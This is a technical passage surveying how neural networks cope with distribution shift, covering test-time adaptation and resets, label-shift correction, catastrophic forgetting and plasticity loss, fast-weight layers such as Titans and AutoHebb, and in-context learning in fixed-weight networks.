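The main loss falls if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Across 75 sets of corrupted images, Sun and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between this agreement and the improvement in accuracy.

On the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C, the online version more than tripled accuracy for many corruption types. The gains on natural changes were smaller. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of 2,000 small photographs, updating the network reduced its error from 16.7% to 15.9%, or about 16 fewer misclassified images. On video frames, recognition of ships improved from 66.7% to 77.8%, while recognition of airplanes stayed at 70.2%. Many airplane frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, and in others even a person could not tell which way was up.

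Later work replaced the rotation task. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022), for example, used the reconstruction of hidden parts of an image. It justifies using unlabelled data from new conditions by the intuition that most of the shift happens in the inputs rather than the labels, which is safer to assume for photographs than for tables. Some sequence models now include layers that are trained while the model runs.

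### Why a changed relation misleads these methods

In the one-input example, a change in ρ does not alter the normalization statistics of x₁. Entropy minimization would still change the network, but the new relation would not affect the direction of that change.

Colored MNIST shows what can go wrong. Take a network that sees only the colour and is 85% confident in the label that went with it in training. After the reversal, that label is right 10% of the time. Let γ be the log-odds of the prediction, initially ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, and let p be the confidence. The derivative of the entropy is −γp(1 − p), so each gradient step of size 1 gives

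γ ← γ + γp(1 − p).

| Updates | Confidence | Accuracy | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 10% | 1.72 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 10% | 1.89 |
| 10 | 96.8% | 10% | 3.09 |

The network makes the same mistakes with more confidence. Its updates use no labels, so they would be the same if the colours had kept their old meaning.

A side task has a similar problem. Suppose a network predicts 0.5 for an input whose answer used to be 1, and a step on the side task raises the prediction. If the answer is now 0, the side task still produces the same step, which now increases the error.

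Newer methods try to avoid reinforcing mistakes. Phuong, Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, alter each image in ways that should preserve its meaning and in ways that should change it. They use the stability of the predictions to judge which are reliable, then lower the entropy of those and raise the entropy of the rest. This may catch errors caused by a strange-looking image, but after a change in P(y|x), a prediction can be stable and still wrong. *EviATTA* (2026), which adapts models that outline structures in medical images, instead adds a small amount of expert guidance because self-generated signals tend to be unreliable under distribution shift.

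### Recent tests on natural shifts

*Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (Turnbull, Grover and colleagues, 2026) tests adaptation on models moved between collections of face images. Adaptation improved performance by up to 11.34%, but the best method depended on the shift. Tent and similar methods did best when the new images were clean. T3A, which adjusts a typical example for each class instead of minimizing entropy, did best when the collections were further apart. The collections also differed in annotation standards, so P(y|x) may have changed too, but the comparison doesn't separate this from changes in the images.

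Results on brain recordings were worse. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that adaptation gave inconsistent gains across several datasets and tasks, and often performed worse than leaving the model unchanged. Methods that adapt by gradient descent were more likely to lower performance, while T3A was more stable and often improved it. A method that works on blurred photographs may therefore fail on another kind of data, and an engineer needs at least some labelled data from the new conditions to check.

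### Long streams and resetting

Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, name two main dangers of adapting for a long time. The network can lose what it learned in training, and errors can accumulate as it learns from its own wrong predictions. With entropy minimization, the network may end up assigning every image to the same class. If it does so with complete confidence, its predictions have zero entropy, which is the best possible score by Tent's measure even though the network is useless.

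In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested adaptation on streams of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually replaced another. They kept the difficulty steady by choosing corruption levels that held a frozen network's accuracy roughly constant. They also proposed a method, RDumb, that minimizes entropy but restores the original weights every 1,000 batches of 64 images. The table gives average accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

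| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalization statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA is a form of entropy minimization that ignores uncertain or repetitive predictions. RDumb is ETA with resets, and EATA adds to ETA a penalty for moving far from the original weights. CoTTA learns from a more stable copy of the network and restores 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. Recomputing the normalization statistics never led to collapse, probably because they are computed afresh for each batch, so errors can't build up.

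Resetting works because the network adapts quickly. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, so predictions are poor for only a short time after a reset. The exact interval between resets mattered little. In a search on other corruptions, every interval from 500 to 2,000 batches gave between 46.0% and 46.7% accuracy.

RDumb's lead was less consistent with other network designs. On the medium streams, it beat EATA with seven of nine designs and was slightly less accurate with the other two. On the hard streams, EATA was more accurate with four of the nine. With one of these designs, even RDumb was less accurate than the frozen network, at 8.0% against 9.3%.

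Several later papers try to improve on fixed resets. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, object that RDumb resets whether or not the network is in danger and discards everything it has learned. Their method measures how concentrated the predictions in a batch are:

C = Σ p̂_c log p̂_c,

where p̂ comes from the average output over the batch. With 1,000 classes, C is about −6.9 if the average prediction is spread evenly and 0 if it all falls on one class. A reset occurs when C exceeds its own running average. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin, and covers more layers if C is further above the average.

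Lim and colleagues report a 44.12% improvement over the best earlier method on the hard streams. This is probably a relative figure, and since accuracy on these streams is low, it may amount to only a few percentage points. The warning signal C can also give false alarms, because it rises when a camera really does record mostly one kind of object for a while, even though the predictions are correct.

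*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also criticizes the sharp drop in accuracy after each reset and the need to choose an interval. But it claims only that its own method performs comparably without tuning, so periodic resetting remains a strong baseline. Any reset to the original weights restores the relation the network learned in training, which doesn't help if that relation no longer holds.

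### Correcting for label shift

Label shift also changes P(y|x), but a network can follow it without new labels because the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) showed how to estimate the new class frequencies from a classifier's predictions.

Take the earlier medical test, with half the training patients sick. Dividing all the training patients by result and true condition gives a confusion matrix:

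| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Negative | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Suppose that later only 18% of results are positive. Let w₁ be the new share of sick patients divided by the old share, and w₂ the same ratio for healthy patients. If the test still works in the same way for each group, then

0.45w₁ + 0.05w₂ = 0.18

0.05w₁ + 0.45w₂ = 0.82.

The solution is w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 1.8, so the share of sick patients has fallen from 50% to 10%. The engineer can then correct each prediction by multiplying its odds by w₁/w₂ = 1/9. For a positive result, this turns odds of 9 to 1 into 1 to 1, the correct 50% chance of illness. The network's weights stay frozen, and the engineer learns of the change from the share of positive results.

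The method assumes that P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose 10% of patients are now sick, but a new instrument also gives positive results for 20% of healthy patients instead of 10%. Then 27% of all patients test positive, and the method estimates that 21% are sick. It gives a patient who tests positive a 71% chance of illness, when the true figure is 33%. The predictions alone can't reveal this mistake, because the old instrument would also give 27% positive results if 21% of patients were sick.

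Two further conditions are that every class in the new data also occurs in the training data and that the matrix is invertible. The matrix would not be invertible for a test that is positive for half of the sick patients and half of the healthy ones, because the share of positive results would be the same however many patients were sick. A weak test also magnifies random error. If it were positive for 55% of sick patients and 45% of healthy ones, an error of 1 percentage point in the share of positive results would become an error of 10 percentage points in the estimated share of sick patients.

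*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two variations. One fills the matrix with predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. The other finds the class frequencies that make the new data most likely, treating the network's probabilities as correct.

### Learners that may refuse to predict

A learner could also decline to predict if the new inputs differ too much from the old ones. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, developed such a method for networks that predict numbers. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs, then either rejects or returns a predictor h. If L is the root mean squared error, the learner must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

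- If it accepts, L_new(h) ≤ min L_old(f) + λ + ε, where λ is the same term as in the domain adaptation bound, but measured with L.
- If the old and new inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

The learner tests whether Φ, the matrix of average products of every pair of features, is nearly the same for the old and new inputs. If two predictors differ by a·φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features, their mean squared difference is aᵀΦa. So if Φ is nearly the same, any two such predictors that almost agree on the old inputs also almost agree on the new ones. The test needs no labels, and the guarantee requires no assumption about the distribution of the new inputs, only a limit on how extreme the labels can be.

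The certificate covers a predictor that the method trains using a form of polynomial regression, so it doesn't apply to a deep network that is already deployed. The method is efficient for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units and bounded inputs. For more general deep networks, the guaranteed running time grows exponentially as the allowed error ε shrinks. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most earlier efficient algorithms in this field need a specific training distribution, such as a Gaussian. It shows that testable learning for classification is computationally harder than learning from perfectly labelled data without a shift, but easier than learning when any of the labels may be wrong.

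The learner may also reject a harmless shift, such as a change in ρ when both x₁ and x₂ are available.

When x₂ is hidden and ρ falls from 0.8 to −0.8, the distribution of x₁ stays the same, so the learner must accept with probability at least 1 − δ. If it returns the best old predictor, 1.8x₁, the root mean squared error rises from 0.6 to 1.71. The guarantee still holds because λ is 2.0, which makes the limit on the error 2.6 + ε. But λ depends on the new labels, so an engineer who sees the learner accept can't tell whether the error is 0.6 or 1.71.

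## What repeated weight updates damage, and designs that limit the damage

Updating a deep network has side effects, even when every example has a correct label. Most weights contribute to many predictions, so a change that corrects one prediction alters others too. Over many updates, the network may lose abilities (catastrophic forgetting) or become worse at learning anything new (loss of plasticity). These problems have different causes, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

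### How new training overwrites old

A small change to the one-input example is enough to produce forgetting. Suppose the model predicts (a + br)x₁, where the clue r is 1 when ρ = 0.8 and is now 0 when ρ = −0.8. The weights a = 0.2 and b = 1.6 are right in both regimes.

Training starts at a = b = 0, with only ρ = 0.8 in the data. Both weights receive the same updates, so each reaches 0.9, which gives the correct total of 1.8. Then ρ falls to −0.8. Because r is now 0, only a affects the prediction, so training moves a to 0.2 and leaves b at 0.9. If ρ returns to 0.8, the total weight is 1.1 instead of 1.8, and the error is 0.85 instead of 0.36.

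The model had enough capacity to fit both regimes. It forgot the first because training on the new data lowered a without raising b to compensate. How much a network forgets depends on how the old and new updates overlap. If r had been −1 in the second regime, training would have raised a and lowered b by equal amounts, and their sum would have stayed at 1.8.

Large networks can forget quickly. *Frozen in Time* (2026) took a model that had learned to simulate many physical systems and fine-tuned it on simulations of flow around a cylinder. Within five passes through the new data, its error on sound-scattering problems was 4.6 to 14.6 times as high as before. The model then trained on real measurements of the same kind of flow and lost its skill on the simulated flow within 20 passes. In *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), language models fine-tuned on a new subject often stopped producing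 code that would compile or stopped following the requested output format.

A drop in accuracy can overstate how much knowledge a network has lost, because a single accuracy score can't distinguish knowledge that is gone from knowledge the network no longer uses. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), earlier studies restored lost abilities with a different prompt, or with brief training on a few old examples. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the loss as sudden and complete, but such quick recovery would be hard to explain if the new training had erased everything.

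### Replay, penalties and separate parameters

Replay mixes stored data from earlier periods into each round of training. In the example, even if only 10% of the data come from ρ = 0.8, gradient descent eventually reaches a = 0.2 and b = 1.6, because those are the only weights that give the best fit to both kinds of data.

A penalty makes it costly to change weights that mattered before. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known version, minimizes

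L_new(w) + λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²,

where w* are the weights after the earlier training, Fᵢ measures how strongly the old predictions depend on weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It needs no old data once the engineer has computed the Fᵢ. In the example, a and b are equally important, so let F = 1 for both. With λ = 1, b stays at 0.9 and a stops at 0.55, halfway between its old value and the one that the new regime needs.

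The engineer can avoid the overlap by freezing the old weights and adding new ones for the new conditions. The model in the example would then store 1.8 for r = 1 and 0.2 for r = 0.

| Update after the change to ρ = −0.8 | Error if ρ = 0.8 returns | Error at ρ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Replay | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Separate weights | 0.36 | 0.36 |

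The penalty does worst here because it scores each weight by itself. Only the sum a + b mattered in the old regime, and the model could have kept it by raising b. To represent this, EWC would need an importance score for every pair of weights, and a network with a million weights has about half a trillion pairs.

Separate weights have other drawbacks. *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry* (2026) notes that freezing layers protects what they contain but greatly limits how much the model can learn. The network also grows with every addition, and each new part learns only from its own data. A compromise is to share the weights but restrict the directions in which they can move. With the subspace method in *Towards Continual Learning*, language models learned the new subject as well as they did with unrestricted training and stayed close to their original abilities. Renewing the restriction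 during training left more room for learning but reduced earlier ability by about 3 to 5 points.

Replay often works better than penalties on real data too. *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (2026) updated forecasting models for 95 separate entities, and the four replay methods retained earlier performance better than the penalty methods. Even replaying a random selection of old records worked well. Generative replay, in which a second model produces imitations of old data, performed nearly as well as retraining on all the data. In *Frozen in Time*, adding a small share of the old simulations to the real measurements also largely restored the lost skill.

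All these defences are useful only if the old relation is worth keeping. If ρ has fallen permanently to −0.8 and the model doesn't receive r, the model should forget the old relation, and replay prevents that. Replaying old and new examples in equal numbers gives the compromise weight of 1.0, with an error of 1.0, while training on new data alone gives a weight of 0.2 and an error of 0.36.

### New products at Bosch

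In a factory, old conditions often continue alongside new ones. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied Bosch maintenance data in which 25 product configurations appeared over five years. A model had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the earlier ones still in production.

The study combined robust optimization with continual learning methods, which update one model while limiting forgetting. Indicators related to maintenance cost were more than 40% lower than with the baselines, which included plain fine-tuning, domain adaptation, online learning and a separate model for each configuration.

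The comparison with separate models is the most interesting result, since a separate model can't forget its configuration when another one arrives. A shared model probably does better because a new configuration has few records of its own, and much of what holds for earlier products also holds for it. But Feuerriegel assumes that machines produce too much data for a manufacturer to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. The 40% saving is relative to other methods that work within that limit, and it doesn't measure how much accuracy the factory loses by not retraining on all its data.

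The Bosch problem also mostly involves adding conditions. A vibration that signalled wear in an old product can still signal wear when a new product arrives. The results are therefore good evidence about preserving relations, but weaker evidence about replacing one that no longer holds.

### Eleven years of web text

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared updates with full retraining. They divided web pages from Common Crawl into 114 monthly collections, from May 2013 to July 2024, and trained language models on them in order. Each model trained on a total of 220 or 440 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first month supplied 110 billion, and the other 113 months supplied equal shares of the rest.

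The alternative was to train a new model from scratch about every two years on the data from all months up to that point. This produced seven models and used 1.16 trillion tokens in total.

The table gives results for models with three billion weights. Each number is the updated model's log perplexity minus that of a model trained from scratch on all the months. Lower is better, and 0.08 means about 8% higher perplexity. Li and colleagues tested every updated model on months before, during and after its latest update, then averaged the results.

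| Method | Tokens | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New data, with step sizes that shrink over the years | 440 billion | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| EWC | 440 billion | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Replay, equal share for every month so far | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Replay, half from the current month | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
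| Replay, half from the current month, with shrinking step sizes | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

Training on new data alone gave the best results for the current month and among the worst for earlier ones. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduced forgetting by about a third, and replay nearly eliminated it. Giving every month an equal share of the training data works badly over a long period, because by the last update the newest month supplies less than 1% of the data. When half the tokens came from the current month and step sizes shrank, replay did as well as retraining when tested on earlier months and better when tested on current ones, with 2.6 times less training.

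This comparison favours updating in two ways. The retrained models are up to two years out of date when tested on a current month, which raises their score in that column. Each was also trained on only as many tokens as the smaller updated model had received by the same date, so even the last one received half as many as the updated model in the table. With 220 billion tokens, the same replay method scored 0.025 on earlier months, clearly worse than retraining. Training from scratch is still the better choice for an engineer who needs one good model on one date, but updating saves computation when someone needs a current model every month.

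No method helped much with later months, where perplexity was 16% to 18% higher than for the model trained on everything. An updated model becomes outdated like any other once it is frozen again.

### When old text gets in the way

Whether replay helps depends on how fast a subject changes. Li and colleagues also tested the models on programming questions from Stack Overflow, mathematics questions from a sister site, and the manuals of two Python libraries, NumPy and PyTorch. The scores are for material from around the time of each update and use the same scale as before.

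| Test material | New data only | Replay, half current | Replay, equal shares | Retraining every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch manual | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy manual | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |

Answers about mathematics stay correct for decades, so old pages remain useful. NumPy dates from 1995 and is most prominent in the older collections. Models trained without replay improved on the NumPy manual until 2016, then gradually forgot it. PyTorch appeared in 2016, so replaying earlier pages takes up training time without teaching the model anything about PyTorch.

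Most of these differences mix changed subject matter with changed relations. The closest test of a concept shift uses Wikipedia passages whose facts had changed between versions, and scores only the proper nouns. The current scores (lower is better) were 0.026 for new data only, 0.029 for replay with half the tokens from the current month, and 0.038 for replay with equal shares. Old text therefore made the models slightly worse at the new facts. The effect was probably small because the surrounding text often shows which period a page comes from, so a model can keep both the old fact and the new one, much as the clue r lets one model hold two weights.

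### When a network stops learning

Forgetting lowers accuracy on old data, while loss of plasticity lowers the accuracy a network can reach on new data, even with plenty of labels. A randomly initialized network retains nothing from old data but is fully plastic.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, used ImageNet photographs to test whether a network loses its ability to learn new tasks. The network learned to distinguish two classes of object, then two others, and so on through thousands of tasks. They scored it on each pair just after training on that pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower the result. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. Later tasks were no harder, so the decline came from the network's earlier training. *Nature* published a later version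 of this research in 2024.

The decline was linked to units becoming inactive, weights growing very large, and the remaining units becoming less varied in what they responded to. Gradient descent works well at first partly because networks start with small random weights, which make the units respond differently from one another and leave most of them in a range where they can still change. Ordinary training randomizes the weights only at the start, and the benefits gradually fade.

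Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding fresh randomness. It trains the network by gradient descent as usual but also tracks how much each unit contributes to the next layer. A simple measure is a running average of

|h| Σ |w_out|,

the size of the unit's activation multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. At regular intervals, the method picks a very small share of the units with the lowest values, gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. A new unit therefore has no effect on the predictions until training finds a use for it. The method also protects new units for a while, since they would otherwise have the lowest scores and be replaced again at once.

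Continual backpropagation maintained plasticity through the whole sequence of tasks. Shrinking the weights also helped considerably, especially when combined with small random changes to them.

Replacing little-used units could cause forgetting, though. Suppose a unit contributes 1.0 in a regime that occurs 1% of the time and nothing otherwise. Its long-run average is 0.01, so it looks less useful than a unit that always contributes 0.05. If the method replaces it, the network will have to relearn that regime the next time it occurs. The ImageNet tasks would not reveal this problem because the network was scored only on the current pair.

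### Several causes at once

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, argue that plasticity loss has several independent causes, so that a remedy for one leaves the others in place. They consider a network to have lost plasticity if it can't reduce its training loss as effectively as a newly initialized network.

The clearest mechanism of damage is a shift in units' inputs. For example, a ReLU unit might have total input u = x + c, where x is always between −5 and 5. At c = 0, its output bends at x = 0, the middle of this range. At c = −6, u is always negative, so the unit outputs 0 for every example. Its gradient is then also 0, so training can't reactivate it unless earlier layers change its inputs. At c = 6, u is always positive, and the unit outputs u unchanged. Training can still adjust such a linearized unit, but a network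 with many of them behaves more like a linear model.

Label changes can push units into these states. Lyle and colleagues trained a small network to memorize random labels for images of digits, then changed the labels. Just after the change, large gradients pushed down the inputs of many units at once, and the number of dead units rose sharply. An activation function whose gradient is never zero prevents dead units but not linearized ones.

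How suddenly the data changes matters too. In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly replaced a share of the random labels on a set of small photographs. They replaced smaller shares more often, so every network underwent about the same total change. Replacing 1% of the labels at a time did little harm, replacing 10% made the decline much faster, and replacing all of them at once was worst. Gradual drift may therefore harm a network less than sudden drift, even when the relation changes by the same amount overall.

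Large target values can also damage plasticity, even when the data doesn't change. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to predict random numbers with a constant added. The larger the constant, the worse the networks later learned new targets. The networks seem to represent the constant along one very strong direction in their features, which makes the other directions harder to train. This would matter for a model that predicts prices or total sales, and subtracting the average from the targets is an obvious precaution.

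Growing weights are another independent cause of plasticity loss. They make the loss function more sensitive to each further weight change, so updates become harder to control. Lyle and colleagues recommend combining weight decay, which limits this growth, with layer normalization, which rescales the inputs of each layer to mean 0 and variance 1 and so keeps units out of the dead and linear ranges. The combination nearly eliminated plasticity loss in several artificial tests and improved results in reinforcement learning on Atari games. Applying the decay evenly seems safer than learning it for every hidden weight, because FADE worked well only in the last layer. There are probably other causes, since *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites newer papers that attribute plasticity loss to spectral collapse or to the curvature of the loss function.

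A network can pass this test of plasticity and still predict poorly on new examples, because the definition concerns the training loss. *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* (2026) discusses earlier findings that networks trained continually on a growing dataset generalize worse than networks trained from scratch on the same data. Starting again removes the problem but discards the earlier training. Shrink-and-perturb is a compromise that reduces all the weights and adds a new random value to each. How much to shrink and perturb the weights depends on the network's design.

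There is therefore a tradeoff between plasticity and memory. EWC holds important weights near their old values, which preserves old predictions but slows learning after a real change. Weight decay and reinitialization keep the network trainable by removing some of what it has stored. The best balance depends on whether old regimes will return, which can't be determined from past data alone.

### Weights that the network rewrites while running

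One way to avoid this conflict is to split the weights into two kinds. Slow weights contain what the network learned in training and stay frozen afterwards. Fast weights start empty for each new sequence of inputs, and the network rewrites them as it processes the sequence. Tracking a new dependency changes only the fast weights, so it cannot damage the slow ones.

In the simplest design, the slow weights turn each item of the input into a key k and a value v, as in an attention layer. The layer then adds their outer product to a matrix S:

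S ← S + vkᵀ.

The outer product of v and k is a table containing the product of every entry of v with every entry of k. For the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 1), its rows are (2, 0) and (1, 0). If the layer also stores the value (0, 3) under the key (0, 1), the rows of the matrix S become (2, 0) and (1, 3). To read from S, the layer multiplies it by a query q. The query (1, 0) returns (2, 1) and the query (0, 1) returns (0, 3), so the layer recovers both values exactly.

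This returns the stored value exactly because the keys are perpendicular. If the second key had been (0.6, 0.8), the query (1, 0) would return (2, 2.8) instead of (2, 1). Fast weights are therefore subject to the same kind of overlap that causes forgetting in ordinary weights. At most d keys with d entries each can be mutually perpendicular, and a long input usually contains more than d items.

Linear attention does exactly the same calculation. It leaves out the step in which ordinary attention turns scores into shares, so the output is

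Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q = Sq.

On the left, the layer uses all earlier items directly, while on the right it keeps only the matrix S and updates it once per item. The results are identical, so one can describe linear attention either as a way of reading the context or as a network that rewrites some of its own weights. Practical versions transform the keys and queries first, and gated versions multiply S by a forgetting factor at each step.

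In the one-input example, if each earlier x₁ is a key and its y is the value, S divided by the number of pairs is the average of x₁y. Reading this average with the new x₁ as the query gives the averaging rule described earlier. The layer still needs past values of y to do this.

### Choosing what to write

Adding every outer product is a poor rule when relations change. Suppose the value stored under the key 1 is 1.8, and the correct value later becomes 0.2. After one more addition, the layer returns 2.0, which is further from the truth than before. A better rule first checks what the matrix already returns for that key, and writes only the difference:

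S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ.

With β = 1, the layer now returns 0.2. The update rule is the LMS rule from the 1960s with a value in place of the label, and it has the same trade-off between lag and noise.

Like LMS, the rule takes one step of gradient descent on a squared error, here ½‖v − Sk‖². Layers trained at run time build on this by taking a gradient step for each item that makes their memory better at predicting v from k. The memory can be a small network instead of a matrix. Ordinary training adjusts the slow weights that produce k and v to improve the final predictions after these run-time updates. Learning the run-time task this way is an advantage over test-time training's rotation task, which an engineer had to pick by hand and which might not help with the main task.

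Titans, a design that Google researchers presented at the end of 2024, adds momentum and forgetting. Its memory M changes by

Z ← ηZ − θ∇ℓ(M)

M ← (1 − α)M + Z,

where ℓ is the memory's prediction error on the current item. An item that the memory already predicts well has a small gradient and causes little new writing. An unexpected item has a large gradient, and because Z carries over from step to step, it also affects what the layer writes next. The network computes η, θ and α from the input, so it can forget quickly in one passage and slowly in another.

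The main tests of Titans measured language modelling and finding details in very long texts. Both require a good memory, but neither separately measures whether the model can follow a relation that reverses partway through. An item can be unexpected because it is noise, so a large error doesn't necessarily mean that the relation has changed.

### A learned signal for when to write

Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026), in *AutoHebb*, let the network decide when to write based on feedback about its answers. Each adaptable layer has fixed weights plus a fast matrix P, which changes after every answer by

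P ← λP + ηm h_out h_inᵀ.

Here h_in and h_out are the layer's input and output activations, λ is a decay rate, and η is a step size. A second, smaller network computes the number m from the last layer's activations and a signal that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If m is close to zero, almost nothing changes. Levine and colleagues used gradient descent over many practice episodes to set the fixed weights, λ, and η, then froze them. P starts at zero in every episode.

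In one test, each episode required the network to infer the hidden order of eight new items, each represented by a random list of 100 numbers. During 20 training trials, the network chose the higher of two neighbouring items and received feedback on whether it was right. The researchers then froze P and tested the network on pairs it had never compared. A similar test had the network judge whether two items belonged to the same group. In the linking tests, a few trials joined two rankings the network had learned separately, or placed a new item in a group. A second version of AutoHebb uses two signals instead of one.

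| Test | AutoHebb, one signal | AutoHebb, two signals | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 90.4% | 98.6% | 87.8% |
| Grouping | 94.5% | 93.3% | 84.4% |
| Joining two rankings | 91.8% | 97.6% | 83.8% |
| Adding an item to a group | 89.2% | 87.2% | 77.6% |

The networks could link two rankings even though their practice had not included such tasks. Four trials comparing the lowest item of one ranking with the highest of the other were enough for them to order the remaining items. Networks that had practised with eight items could also rank 20. When the researchers repeated one pair many times, which disrupts some other learning methods, m shrank and the network kept the rest of the ranking.

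Levine and colleagues also tested a switch between tasks. The network learned a ranking and then a grouping, or the reverse, with no cue about which task it was doing. After both, the version with two signals was about 88% accurate on ranking and 77% on grouping in either order. The version with one signal did much worse and was near chance on grouping. EWC scored about 50% on everything, but this is weak evidence about how well it prevents forgetting. It had no practice episodes to learn how to infer rankings or groups, so it may have had nothing useful to retain.

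The relevant rule changed during this test, and the network had to detect the change from feedback alone. But the final score counted both rules, so the network had to retain the old rule as well as learn the new one to score well. A test of tracking would reverse the ranking of the same items halfway through an episode and score only the new order. The network would then have to overwrite what it had just stored, and a value of m that protects old associations could slow it down.

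## Adapting through context while the weights stay fixed

AutoHebb stores what it learns in a matrix that it rewrites after every answer, but a network can also learn at run time without changing any weights. Its fixed weights encode a rule for updating an estimate of the current dependency, which is held in its activations. The network needs recent labelled examples in its input and training that produces a rule suited to the changes that will occur later.

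### A learning rule held in fixed weights

Suppose a recurrent network carries an activation a from step to step as its current estimate of the weight on x₁. When a new pair arrives, the network computes

a ← a + α(y − ax₁)x₁.

This is the LMS rule, except that a is an activation and the step size α is one of the fixed weights. A few more units with fixed weights can approximate the multiplications. With α = 0.5, x₁ = 1 and y = 1.8 at every step, a rises from 0 to 0.9, 1.35 and 1.58. If y then drops to 0.2, a falls to 0.89, 0.54 and 0.37. Someone who saw only the predictions would probably conclude that the weights were changing.

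Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate learning algorithms that change weights. Their theorem covered most of the networks and algorithms then in use. To demonstrate this, they converted a network that learned by backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, into a fixed-weight system. Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, gave a method for designing such networks. Signals circulating in loops store what the network has learned, and the weights encode the learning algorithm.

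Ordinary training can find such a rule without an engineer designing it. In 1996, Feldkamp, Puskorius and Moore published work on adaptation in fixed-weight networks. Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), in *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent*, trained recurrent networks on many quadratic functions, a different one in each episode. At every step, the network received a new x and the correct answer for the previous x. Gradient descent adjusted the weights to make the predictions accurate as early in each episode as possible. After training, the network could learn a new quadratic function with its weights fixed.

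The network needs the previous answer as an input because it could not otherwise tell one quadratic from another. Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, in *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, named time series with changing behaviour among the possible applications. But in the quadratic experiments, the function changed only between episodes, when the network started afresh. The networks learned to identify a new relation, which is easier than noticing that a relation has just been replaced.

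Most early systems needed the correct answers for as long as they ran. Klos, Kalle Kossio and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical learning of dynamics*, built recurrent networks that can work without them after a short learning phase. In one test, they trained the networks to produce oscillations with periods of 10, 15 and 20, then fixed all the weights. A network given only the difference between its output and a new target settled into oscillations with other periods, including some slightly outside the trained range. The oscillations continued after the researchers removed this error signal.

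To make the output stable, they also held constant a second output that indicated which oscillation the network was producing. This helps the network remember a pattern but prevents it from tracking changes. If the target's period changed after the error signal was gone, the network would keep producing the old period.

### How attention can take a gradient step

A transformer can receive the examples all at once instead of one per step. Suppose its input contains n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) followed by a new x. To fit a linear model to the pairs by gradient descent, one would minimize

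½ Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)².

The gradient at w = 0 is −Σ yᵢxᵢ, so one step of size η gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the new input is

w·x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

A linear attention layer computes Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q). If its fixed matrices produce xᵢ as the key, ηyᵢ as the value and the new x as the query, it outputs the same prediction, Σ ηyᵢ(xᵢ·x). With η = 1/n and one input, this is also the averaging rule from the one-input example.

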